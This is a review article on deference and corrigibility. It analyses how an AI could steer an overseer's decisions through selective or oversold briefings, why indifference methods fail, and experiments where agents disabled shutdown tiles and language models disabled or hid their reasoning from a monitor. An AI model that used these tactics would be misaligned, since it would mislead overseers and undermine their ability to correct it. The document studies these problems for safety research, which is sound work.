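# Non-manipulative deference by AI systems that can influence the human choices they defer to

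## Why deference needs a human decision that the AI has not shaped

In AI safety research, deference means that an AI system lets a human make a decision and acts on it, even where the system would have chosen otherwise. The human who decides is the overseer, whom some authors call the "principal", "programmer" or "user". Researchers are interested in deference because developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable system will pursue the goals they intended. If it does not, an overseer has a chance to correct the mistake, as long as the system stops when told to.

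An operator who can switch off a simple machine such as a lathe controls it, because the lathe does not select what the operator knows about it. But an AI system that answers questions, writes reports and recommends options supplies much of what its overseer knows when making a decision. Such a system could obey every instruction and still lead the overseer to give the instruction on which it scores best. Research on non-manipulative deference concerns how far, and in what ways, an AI may affect a human decision before obeying that decision no longer counts as deference.

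### Deference and corrigibility

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) surveys twenty-nine research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. One is deference to humans, which Critch and Krueger describe as a system "actively deferring to humans on certain decisions", possibly even when the system believes it better understands what is right or what people will later prefer.

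In their example, Allan is bed-ridden but alert, and his doctor, Betty, is confident that a dose of anaesthetic would help him sleep. The law requires her to ask for his consent, and she expects him to refuse. Betty defers to Allan if she asks and then accepts his refusal, even though she could secretly give him the drug with his other medicines and thinks he would be better off for it.

Critch and Krueger acknowledge that this kind of deference can cause harm, since many people could suffer or die if an AI that managed a city's electrical grid shut it down because a single person said so. The hospital case also allows for a different problem. Betty could influence Allan's answer without going as far as drugging him in secret. She could dwell on the bad night ahead and leave out the side effects, or wait until he is too tired to argue. If he then says yes, she has asked, he has answered and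 she has acted on his answer. Whether she deferred to him depends on what she did before he answered, and a definition that covers only the asking and the acting doesn't address that.

Corrigibility is a broader idea, and it does mention what happens beforehand. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they give four informal criteria:

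1. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive its programmers.
3. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, if they break, or at least tell the programmers about the breakage.
4. It must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new systems.

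The ban on manipulation is needed because most goals an agent could have would give it a reason to manipulate. Suppose an agent maximises a utility function U, a numerical score over outcomes, but its programmers meant to give it a different function, U\*. Switching to U\* would be a loss as measured by U, so the agent does better by its own score if the programmers go on believing that U and U\* are the same. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) similarly describes corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions "without inappropriately influencing them", a definition that depends on which influence counts as inappropriate.

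### The order of events

Soares and colleagues describe the situation in three steps. The agent first takes an action, a₁. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent observes which. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a₂. The probability that the programmers press the button after a given a₁ is written p(press; a₁). In terms of deference, the AI's first action affects the overseer's decision, and the AI's response to that decision produces the outcome.

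Obedience concerns only how the AI responds to the overseer's decision. An AI is perfectly obedient if it stops whenever the overseer says stop and continues whenever the overseer says continue, and this places no restriction on its first action, a₁. But the probability of each decision depends on a₁, so in choosing a₁ the AI partly chooses the instruction that it will later follow. This makes the appeal to obedience circular, because the AI's own earlier action may explain why the overseer told it to continue. In the limiting case, a₁ pushes the probability of each decision to 0 or 1, so the AI has already determined what the overseer will say.

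An agent's first action can change the probability that the programmers press the shutdown button without being manipulative, so we can't detect manipulation just by checking for such a change. Soares and colleagues give the case of an agent that takes extra trouble to make sure that a subsidiary agent it builds is also corrigible. The programmers see this, feel reassured and become less likely to press the button, but nobody would call what the agent did manipulative.

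### The briefing example

In this invented example, an AI briefs an overseer, who then decides whether a project continues. The AI always obeys the decision. The project is good with probability 0.4 and bad with probability 0.6. The overseer knows these odds but can learn more only from the briefing. Continuing is worth +10 to the overseer if the project is good and −10 if it is bad, and stopping is worth 0. The AI's objective gives it 10 if the project continues, whatever its quality, and 0 if it stops.

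| Briefing | Which projects look good | Chance of continuing | AI's expected reward | Overseer's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | The AI reports nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full | All good ones, no bad ones | 0.4 | 4 | +4 |
| Selective | All good ones, two thirds of bad ones | 0.8 | 8 | 0 |
| Overselling | All good ones, five sixths of bad ones | 0.9 | 9 | −1 |

If the AI is silent, the overseer knows only the odds. Continuing would be worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so the overseer stops. After a full briefing, the overseer continues only the good projects, which is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4. The other two briefings let some bad projects through. Let q be the share of bad projects that look good. If the overseer continues whenever the briefing is favourable, the chance of continuing is 0.4 + 0.6q, the AI's reward is 4 + 6q and the overseer's value is 4 − 6q. The reward and the value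 always add up to 8, so making more bad projects look good raises the AI's reward and lowers the overseer's value by the same amount.

The AI obeys in all four rows, so an auditor who checked only whether it ignored orders to stop would find no violations and would have no reason to prefer the full briefing to the overselling one.

### Why a rational overseer accepts the selective briefing

Overselling works only on an overseer who takes the briefings at face value. Under that policy, only 0.4/0.9 of favourable briefings, or about 44%, are for good projects, so continuing after one has an expected value of about −1.1. An overseer who knew the policy would stop every time, and the AI would gain nothing.

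The selective briefing works without such a mistake. Favourable briefings arrive with probability 0.8, and half of them concern good projects (0.4/0.8 = 0.5). At even odds, continuing and stopping are both worth 0 to the overseer. If the overseer resolves the tie by continuing, the AI gets its 8. The AI loses little by avoiding the tie. If it let three fifths of the bad projects look good instead of two thirds, a favourable briefing would mean a good project 53% of the time. The overseer would then have a positive reason to continue (an expected value of +0.4 overall), and the AI would still get 7.6, nearly double what it would get under full disclosure.

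The mechanism is well known in economics. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants just verdicts, where 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if she had no evidence, and would convict only the guilty 30% if an investigation revealed everything. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that marks all the guilty defendants and three sevenths of the innocent ones as guilty. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and is "fully aware that the investigation was designed to maximize the probability of conviction".

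The judge is making no error. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, requires only that her possible later beliefs average out to the belief she started with. She ends up certain of innocence 40% of the time and at even odds 60% of the time, so her average probability of guilt is 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. In the briefing example, the overseer is certain that the project is bad with probability 0.2 and at even odds with probability 0.8, so the average probability that it is good is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Both senders give a clear "no" in a minority of cases, which makes them credible enough in all the remaining cases to raise the receiver's belief just to the point where the decision changes. Neither receiver benefits. The judge's verdicts are correct 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing the evidence, and the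 overseer's expected value is 0, the same as if the sender had said nothing.

The result depends on the strong assumption that the sender fixes the investigation in advance, the receiver sees which one it is, and the sender does not distort or conceal the findings. Kamenica and Gentzkow give examples where this nearly holds, such as prosecutors' legal duty to disclose evidence and the public registration of clinical trials. An AI would meet the assumption to the extent that its overseer knows its briefing policy, which would be hard for anyone using a present-day system. But dropping the assumption does not help the sender, because Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that no other form of communication with a rational receiver yields a larger gain. In the briefing example, an AI can therefore get more than 8 by informing or misinforming the overseer only if the overseer is wrong about what the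 AI is doing.

The selective briefing does not require a false statement either. The AI could choose a test that every good project passes and that two thirds of bad projects also pass, then report the result honestly. A large enough deduction from the AI's score for false statements would eliminate overselling that depends on lies, but the AI would still score 8 for a lenient test and 4 for a strict one. Soares and colleagues make the general objection that an agent that is penalized for "deception", but still benefits when its programmers hold a mistaken belief, has a reason to search for ways of producing that belief that fall outside the definition. They add that running the search is itself a bad sign, even if the programmers are confident that it will fail, and that a system with no reason to search is a better design.

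### Silence also settles the decision

Every informative briefing affects what the overseer decides, so an AI that must have no effect on the decision cannot give one. In the first row of the table, which shows this case, the overseer stops every project, including the 40% that are good, and misses the +4 that a full briefing would have brought.

Silence can also favour the AI over the overseer. If the project is instead good with probability 0.6, an uninformed overseer continues, because 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = +2. The AI then does best by staying silent, which earns it the maximum reward of 10. A full briefing would earn it only 6 but would raise the overseer's value from 2 to 6. Silence is one of the AI's available first actions, and whether it favours the AI or the overseer depends on what the overseer would do uninformed.

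Some researchers have proposed classing all intentional influence by an AI as manipulative, because nobody can reliably distinguish manipulation from other influence. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reply in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost any system in contact with people influences them, and that many are useful only because they do. A program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn faster has an incentive to change the pupils' beliefs, and would be worthless without that incentive. People can also ask to be influenced, for example when they want a recommender system to interest them in mathematics.

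A related difficulty is defining influence, because an effect must be measured against a baseline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) compare how a person's preferences develop under the AI's policy with how they would have developed under an inaction policy, in which the AI does nothing. Any difference counts as influence. When they require the AI to cause no difference, inaction is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. This rule would also forbid beneficial influence, which they say may be the main value of systems such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots.

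### What makes influence manipulative

An account of deference therefore has to distinguish counsel, which leaves the decision the overseer's own, from manipulation, which makes it no longer properly theirs. Presenting relevant information fairly, for example, is counsel. These definitions leave open where the boundary lies, and the main proposals disagree about it.

Research on current chatbots uses a similar pair of terms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest argument so that the person authentically endorses the new belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of changes in belief and behaviour among 10,101 participants, describes manipulation as circumventing or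 degrading a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. It distinguishes process harm, which lies in the attempt to subvert someone's deliberation whether or not it succeeds, from outcome harm, which requires that the person's belief or behaviour changed to their detriment. An AI that oversells a project to an overseer who stops it anyway has caused process harm but not outcome harm.

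Carroll and colleagues (2023) sort existing definitions of manipulation by four features: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The same conduct in the briefing example can count as manipulation under some of these definitions but not others.

A system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. The AI in the example has this incentive whichever briefing it gives, because its objective rewards continuing in every row, so incentive alone does not distinguish the full briefing from the selective one. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive, since a language model may pick up manipulative habits by imitating text from the internet.

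Under the paper's definition, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour will affect some objective. This distinguishes an AI that picks the lenient test so that more projects continue from one that picks it because it is cheap to run, although the overseer does equally badly in both cases. A definition without intent would also count accidents as manipulation, such as a harmful action that a system happens to try once while exploring. But researchers have no agreed way to measure intent in an AI, and most existing formal definitions require access to the system's goals and its model of the world, which language models do not expose.

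Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their view, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. Coercion, as they see it, narrows a person's acceptable options but leaves their power to decide intact. By this standard, overselling is manipulation, but the selective briefing is not when the overseer knows the policy. That verdict is hard to accept fully, because the overseer gets no benefit from the AI's knowledge despite knowing exactly what the AI is doing. The standard also leaves unclear whether the person must be aware of the system's decision procedure, its training, or merely the fact that a system is at work.

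Whether an action is harmful depends on what it is compared with. The 2023 paper discusses a definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off on balance without it. Compared with silence, the selective briefing does no harm, because both leave the overseer at 0. Compared with the full briefing, it leaves them worse off by 4. Overselling is harmful by either comparison. So we can call the selective briefing harmful only if we first accept that the overseer was entitled to the full one, which is close to the question the definition was supposed to answer.

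Telling only the truth does not rule out manipulation. The same paper gives the example of someone who wants to keep a friend off a plane and recounts recent crashes, all of them real. Whether a better criterion than truthfulness exists is disputed, and the forum post *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* guesses that manipulation, corrigibility and related concepts have no precise definition useful for technical alignment work.

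### Influence on beliefs and influence on values

In the briefing example, the AI affects the overseer's beliefs about the project but not the overseer's values, which stay fixed at +10 for a good project and −10 for a bad one. The last column of the table uses these values. An AI might instead change the values themselves. Suppose it makes the overseer value the results of a bad project as highly as those of a good one. The overseer then continues every time, and the AI earns 10. The policy is worth +10 by the overseer's new values, which is the best possible result, but −2 by the old ones.

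In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues model an AI that can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. At first, Bob wants the system never to show him such material, even if he would later come to like it. Once converted, he wants the system always to show it. If the AI scores each step by Bob's values at that moment, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores +100, so over three or more steps the best policy is to convert him. No policy is best under both sets of values. They also note that the same numbers could describe a case where the influence seems welcome, which suggests that the mathematics alone may not determine which of Bob's sets of values the system should follow.

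When an AI has misled an overseer about a fact, the overseer can in principle discover the truth and object, but an overseer whose values have changed may look back on the whole process and approve of it. The same paper describes Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more reliably than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made her first request.

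In practice the two kinds of influence are hard to tell apart. For example, an assistant that makes Alice less anxious about fast food may have changed her estimate of the risk or how much the risk matters to her, and she might not be able to say which. The 2023 paper on manipulation lists separating a person's beliefs from their preferences as an open problem, and the model with Bob combines beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single "cognitive state".

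## Removing the AI's incentive to influence the decision

In the briefing example, the AI gains by overselling because its reward depends on what the overseer decides. Several researchers have proposed changing the AI's objective so that the AI scores the same whichever way the overseer decides. It would then gain nothing by pushing the overseer towards one answer, and its designers would not need to define manipulation in order to forbid it.

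### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong proposed the earliest version, utility indifference, in 2010, and Soares and colleagues analysed it in their 2015 paper. Whenever the overseer tells the AI to stop, the AI receives a reward just large enough to make up for what it expects to lose by stopping.

Carey and Everitt write the method with two reward functions. R_N is the AI's reward for its normal task, and R_S rewards it for shutting down. H is the overseer's instruction, with H = 1 for continue and H = 0 for stop. After a first action a₁, such as giving a briefing, the AI's score is

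- R_N, if H = 1
- R_S + f(a₁), if H = 0

and the compensation is

f(a₁) = E[R_N | H = 1; a₁] − E[R_S | H = 0; a₁].

The first term of f is the normal reward that the AI expects, given a₁, in the cases where the overseer says continue. The second is the shutdown reward that it expects in the cases where the overseer says stop. (Carey and Everitt's printed algorithm has R_N in place of R_S in the compensated score, apparently a misprint, since the terms cancel only with R_S.)

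Let p be the probability that the overseer says continue after a₁. The AI's expected score is p × E[R_N | H = 1; a₁] + (1 − p) × (E[R_S | H = 0; a₁] + f(a₁)). Substituting for f leaves E[R_N | H = 1; a₁], which doesn't contain p, so the AI can't raise its score merely by making "continue" more likely. It can't raise its compensation by disobeying either, because f depends only on the first action. Once the overseer has said stop, the AI does best by shutting down, which earns it R_S.

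In the briefing example, R_N is 10 and R_S is 0, so the compensation is 10. A full briefing scores 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (0 + 10) = 10, and overselling scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (0 + 10) = 10. If the AI stays silent, the overseer never says continue, so the expected reward in the cases where the overseer says continue is undefined. Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference therefore assumes that the overseer has some chance of giving each instruction, whatever the AI does.

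A more serious problem is that the AI can still gain by getting the overseer to say stop *when* things have gone badly, even though it gains nothing by changing how often the overseer says stop. Suppose the AI takes a gamble that yields 20 half the time and 0 otherwise, and arranges for the overseer to stop it whenever the gamble fails. Whenever the overseer says continue, the gamble has yielded 20, and the formula uses that figure to compensate the AI for being stopped. The AI therefore scores 20 either way, although the gamble yields only 10 on average.

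### Causal indifference

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference (2016) removes this problem by treating the instruction as if someone had set it from outside. Causal models write this as do(H = 1), which means fixing H at 1 regardless of what would normally determine it. The AI chooses the policy that maximises

E[R_N | do(H = 1)] + E[R_S | do(H = 0)].

The AI calculates its normal reward assuming the overseer says continue and its shutdown reward assuming the overseer says stop, then adds the two. It ignores any effect of its own behaviour on which instruction it will get. The gamble now contributes only its average of 10 to the first term, because fixing the instruction at "continue" keeps the failures in the calculation. The formula also works for silence, since it doesn't require any real chance that the overseer will say continue.

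The change repairs two known failures of utility indifference. One is that an AI that maximises E[R_N | H = 1; a₁] prepares only for the cases where nobody stops it, so it has no reason to maintain equipment that matters only in a shutdown. Suppose that maintaining a shutdown mechanism reduces the AI's normal reward from 10 to 9, and that R_S deducts k points if the AI fails to shut down after a stop order. A utility-indifferent AI scores 9 if it maintains the mechanism and 10 if it lets the mechanism break. The deduction doesn't help, because the compensation cancels it. With a broken mechanism the compensation is 10 + k, so the score after a stop order is −k + 10 + k = 10.

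A causally indifferent AI scores 9 + 0 = 9 for maintaining the mechanism and 10 − k for neglecting it, so it maintains the mechanism if k is greater than 1. The same reasoning applies to subagents, which are other systems an AI might build to help it. A utility-indifferent AI has no reason to avoid building an incorrigible subagent that keeps running after a stop order. Carey and Everitt count an AI as shut down only if its subagents have also shut down, so a causally indifferent AI incurs the deduction if it builds such a subagent.

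Neither version gives the AI a reason to make sure that the overseer is properly informed.

### What an indifferent AI does with a briefing

Suppose the AI loses reward for the effort of writing a briefing. The penalty is 0 for silence, 0.5 for overselling and 1 for a full briefing. Overselling takes less effort than a full briefing because the AI can praise most projects without inspecting them closely. The AI always obeys a stop order, so the shutdown term is 0 for every briefing and a causally indifferent AI scores 10 minus the penalty. The table compares it with an ordinary AI, which gets its original reward minus the same penalty. As before, the figure for overselling assumes that the overseer believes the briefing.

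| Briefing | Writing cost | Ordinary AI's score | Causally indifferent AI's score | Overseer's expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Overselling | 0.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | −1 |
| Full | 1 | 3 | 9 | +4 |

The causally indifferent AI stays silent, so the overseer stops every project and misses out on the 4 that a full briefing would have been worth. If the designers bar silence, this AI oversells the projects because that takes less effort than a full briefing. The ordinary AI also oversells, but it does so to get more projects continued. The overseer ends up with −1 whichever AI does the overselling.

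An AI with no reason to manipulate may therefore still leave the overseer uninformed or misled. Indifference removes the benefit the AI gets from a particular decision but gives it no reason to inform the overseer, so its choice of briefing depends on whatever else affects its score, which here is the effort of writing. If full briefings happened to take the least effort, the AI would write those.

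Indifference does reduce the bonus needed to make the AI honest. The ordinary AI scores 5.5 higher by overselling than by giving a full briefing, so the designers would have to add a bonus larger than that to get a full briefing from it. The causally indifferent AI needs a bonus of just over 1 to prefer the full briefing to silence, or just over 0.5 if silence is unavailable. But to award the bonus, the designers must be able to tell a full briefing from an overselling one, which is the judgement they hoped to avoid.

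Carey and Everitt give an example in which both kinds of indifference lead to manipulation. An overseer is equally likely to want the AI shut down or left running and, unless manipulated, asks for shutdown exactly when they want it. The AI's normal reward is slightly higher if it manipulates, whatever the instruction, so an indifferent AI manipulates and then obeys. As a result, some overseers who want a shutdown don't ask for one, and the overseer's average utility is −¼, which is worse than if the AI had shut down. To prove that indifference can keep an AI under control, Carey and Everitt have to assume separately that the overseer remains vigilant, meaning they request shutdown whenever the available information favours it.

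### Path-specific objectives

Causal indifference stops the AI from optimising through one variable, the overseer's instruction. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this to any part of the world that designers want an AI to leave out of its plans. The paper calls such a part "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example, because designers would struggle to rank them and arguably should not try.

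The method starts from a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables affect which. An AI can have an incentive to control a variable only if a chain of arrows runs from its action through that variable to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the chain for the purpose of scoring, in three steps:

1. The designers choose a default action and estimate how the delicate variables would turn out if the AI took it.
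2. For each action that the AI could take, they calculate the reward with the delicate variables held at those default values. The action's other effects count as usual.
3. The AI takes the action with the highest reward on this calculation.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, whom the agent could push into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. Under the path-specific objective, the agent evaluates the short path as if the person were still standing there, so pushing brings no benefit and the agent takes the long path.

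However, the agent isn't trying to keep the person's position fixed, and it takes the short path if the person falls into the river for some other reason. The objective therefore differs from a rule that forbids all influence. Farquhar and colleagues interpret the agent as not intending to affect the delicate variable, although it may do so as a side effect.

In the briefing example, the delicate variable is the overseer's decision. If the default action is silence, the AI scores every option as though the overseer will stop the project, so silence scores 0, overselling −0.5 and a full briefing −1. If the default is a full briefing, the AI assumes that the overseer will continue the 40% of projects that are good, and the scores become 4, 3.5 and 3. The better default raises all three scores by 4, but the AI still chooses silence because a briefing now affects its score only through the points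 it loses for writing one.

Designers also have to estimate what would have happened under the default. When a decision's effects play out over several steps, designers generally can't learn this from experiments alone and need a simulation or further assumptions. Where a full simulation is impossible, Farquhar and colleagues suggest cruder substitutes, such as holding the delicate variable at its initial value. These substitutes may be inaccurate, but they still remove the incentive as long as the AI's action doesn't affect the value the designers fill in.

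### When influence happens without an incentive

A path-specific objective is safe only if the delicate variable is also what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable variable to a puzzle box, which opens when pressed the right way in the right places but withstands clumsy handling. They think political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically even when others try to influence them from many directions. But they have no general way to prove that a variable is stable.

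They tested the method in a simulation of a content recommender, with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender received a reward of 1 for each click, and users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. An ordinary recommender therefore had an incentive to make its users' tastes more predictable. The researchers treated those tastes as delicate. Over 100 runs of each method, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in tastes with no meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to training time.

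Users' tastes kept drifting even though the recommender no longer benefited from changing them. They changed somewhat even when it picked articles at random, because any article made users more interested in its topic. Accurate recommendations sped up the drift because they showed users the same topics more often.

The overseer in the briefing example is unstable in the same sense. Any briefing moves the decision, and the one that takes the least effort, apart from staying silent, moves it in the wrong direction. Farquhar and colleagues also describe a harder case, in which the content that a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. Even without an incentive to radicalise the user, the recommender would still have a reason to show that content.

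### The Corrigibility Transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) gives a different construction, which converts an existing goal into one that accepts updates. An update is any change to the AI's goal made through a channel its developers have approved. Shutdown counts as an update that changes the AI's goal to shutting down immediately.

The construction relies on giving the AI a free way to refuse. Alongside each ordinary action, the AI chooses whether to accept or reject any update that arrives while it acts. If rejection costs nothing, an AI that wants to keep its goal has no need to disable the off switch or hide evidence from its developers, as long as those cost something. It can just refuse. Hudson then scores each action as though the AI had refused, and adds a small bonus if it accepts:

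R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ × 1(i = 1).

Here s is the current situation and a is the ordinary action. The subscript i is 0 if the AI rejects updates and 1 if it accepts them. Q_G(s, a₀) is the total future reward that the AI predicts under its original goal G if it takes action a, rejects updates and keeps pursuing G. The last term adds a positive bonus δ when i is 1. The new goal is myopic, so the AI considers only its immediate reward, but it still takes account of long-term consequences because Q_G includes them.

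Suppose that an AI expects a reward of 10 from finishing its task, that its developers are about to shut it down, and that unplugging the off switch would cost it 1. With δ = 1, the scores are:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, reject shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept shutdown | 0 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch, reject shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch, accept shutdown | 9 | 10 |

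Under the original goal, the AI rejects the shutdown. If its developers took away that option, it would unplug the switch instead. Under the transformed goal, it does the task with the switch connected and accepts the shutdown.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the AI's best actions would be the same in a world where approved updates never changed its goal. He proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible if the goal does not value avoiding updates for its own sake. He also proves that, until an update arrives, the AI performs as well as it would have without the transformation. This second result assumes that the world responds to the AI the same way whatever its goal.

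The construction also avoids a flaw that Soares and colleagues identified in utility indifference. A utility-indifferent AI receives the reward that it *believes* it would have earned, which gives it an incentive to become overoptimistic before a shutdown. Hudson's AI can receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so tampering with its own beliefs happens too late to increase the reward. Hudson also extends the right of refusal to every subagent that the AI creates and penalises creating incorrigible ones. This works in a simplified model where the designers already know which actions create such subagents.

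### Experiments on the transformation

Hudson first trained agents in a gridworld, a simple simulated world made of squares. Each agent earned a reward of 32 for reaching a goal square, and on the way it crossed tiles that could shut it down with 90% probability. One tile gave an approved shutdown command, which the agent could accept or ignore, and the other gave an unapproved one. The agent could also go out of its way to push a button that disabled a tile. Hudson trained each type of agent 64 times. When the unapproved tile was already off, the results were:

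| Type of agent | Accepted shutdown | Ignored shutdown | Disabled the approved tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.8% | 85.9% | 0% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting shutdown | 9.4% | 82.8% | 0% |
| Unable to ignore shutdown | 1.6% | 0% | 79.7% |
| Transformed goal | 92.2% | 0% | 0% |

The agents that could not ignore a shutdown command almost never shut down, because they usually disabled the tile before it could give the command. The agents with the transformed goal did not disable the tile, and they accepted the command nearly every time they received it.

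A second experiment found the same pattern. Agents collected ripe and unripe fruit, but picking unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update that made them collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, ordinary agents picked an average of 7.8 fruits under supervision per episode and rejected the updates. Agents that had to accept updates avoided them by avoiding supervision, and picked only 0.3 supervised fruits per episode. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 97.7% of episodes, after about two steps on average. A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well, at 96.4%. Where fruit was scarce, however, the acceptance rate was 74.4% with the reward and 95.0% with the transformed goal.

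In an August 2026 revision, Hudson added an experiment with three language models: Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. Each model received 64 programming problems whose tests no honest solution could pass. Hudson prompted the models to cheat and warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so on 87.5%, 32.8% and 100% of the problems respectively. When Hudson prompted them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to actually disable it, the rates fell to 3.1%, 0% and 0%.

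This is weaker evidence than the gridworlds provide, because the models had not been trained on a transformed goal. They were told not to disable the monitor and mostly complied. The results on concealment are harder to interpret. Kimi-K2.5 tried to disguise its reasoning 42.3% of the time when it could not disable the monitor, and 0.2% of the time under the transformed prompt. But giving it the option to disable the monitor did not by itself reduce concealment, which was 46.6%. If the model had reasoned as the theory assumes, being able to escape the monitor without penalty would have made the disguise unnecessary.

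### Whether an incentive to influence updates remains

The transformed goal gives the AI no reason to give up anything to prevent an approved update. It also gives the AI no reason to provoke one, since the AI receives the bonus δ for being willing to accept updates, whether or not any arrive. To that extent, Hudson removes the incentive to influence whether developers send an update. The protection does not cover unapproved changes, and in the gridworld Hudson counted disabling the unapproved tile as the correct behaviour.

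The formula gives the same score to two actions that differ only in whether they prevent updates, so the AI may take either. Hudson acknowledges this in a footnote and recommends setting up the update channel so that disrupting it lowers the AI's score. The first gridworld met that condition because pushing the button took extra steps, so the experiment did not test what an agent does when preventing updates leaves its score unchanged. The formula also gives the AI no reason to repair an update channel that breaks by itself. Repairs take effort, and a working channel adds nothing to the score, which is calculated as if the AI will reject every update.

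Hudson suggests a variant for goals that favour some updates, such as an update that would also make the AI more capable. It scores each action by the predicted reward from rejecting updates or from accepting them, whichever is higher. This leaves another gap, because the score again depends on how likely an update is. The AI therefore has a reason to encourage its developers to send the updates that its original goal favours.

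The largest gap is that the AI may still influence the decision through actions it takes for other reasons. Suppose the overseer's order to stop a project is an update that the AI may accept or reject. The transformed goal scores each briefing as though the project will continue regardless, so silence gets 10 + δ, overselling 9.5 + δ and a full briefing 9 + δ. These are the causal indifference scores plus a constant, δ. The AI stays silent, or oversells if it can't stay silent, and then accepts whatever the overseer decides.

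Hudson states that the transformation does not itself ensure that the AI keeps people informed enough to request a shutdown when they should, and suggests that developers add this requirement to the original goal. In the briefing example, the original goal's reward for a full briefing would have to outweigh the extra work of writing one. Developers would then need to specify what the overseer ought to know, and any mistake in that specification would carry over into the transformed goal.

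## Treating the human's decision as evidence of what they want

An indifferent AI gains nothing from either decision, so it has no reason to help the overseer decide well. An alternative is an assistance game, in which the AI's objective is to satisfy the overseer's preferences, but it does not know at the start what they are. The overseer's decision therefore gives the AI information it needs.

### The off-switch game

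Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed the simplest case. An AI is considering an action whose value to the overseer is U. The overseer knows U, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options:

1. It can act without asking, which is worth U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the action and wait. The overseer then either allows the action, which is worth U, or switches the AI off, which is worth 0.

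A rational overseer allows the action only if U is at least 0. Waiting therefore preserves the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. The AI's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the best it could do on its own:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the AI thinks that U could be either positive or negative. The AI then does best by leaving its off switch alone. This holds even if the AI is confident that the action is good, although the incentive shrinks as its confidence grows.

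The result depends on a link between the overseer's decision and U. If the overseer decided by tossing a coin, the AI could always do at least as well by acting or stopping itself as by deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare that case to Soares and colleagues' results on indifference, where the best the designers can achieve is an AI that is indifferent to whether it is on or off.

To fit the briefing example to this game, suppose the AI now shares the overseer's aims. It knows that the project would move some staff to another city, but not whether the overseer would mind. The overseer knows whether they would mind such a move, but can learn about it only from the briefing. As before, the project is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.4 and −10 with probability 0.6. Overselling here means playing down the move, so that an overseer who would object still continues the project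 five times out of six.

| What the AI does | Chance that the project continues | Value to the overseer and the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acts without asking | 1 | −2 |
| Stops the project | 0 | 0 |
| Gives a full briefing and obeys | 0.4 | 4 |
| Oversells the project and obeys | 0.9 | −1 |

The AI gives the full briefing, although nobody has defined manipulation for it or penalised manipulation. Misleading the overseer would spoil the evidence that the AI is trying to get. Unlike an indifferent AI, it still prefers the full briefing when writing takes effort. With the same deductions for writing effort as earlier, the full briefing scores 3, silence scores 0 and overselling scores −1.5.

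### An AI that is wrong about what the overseer wants

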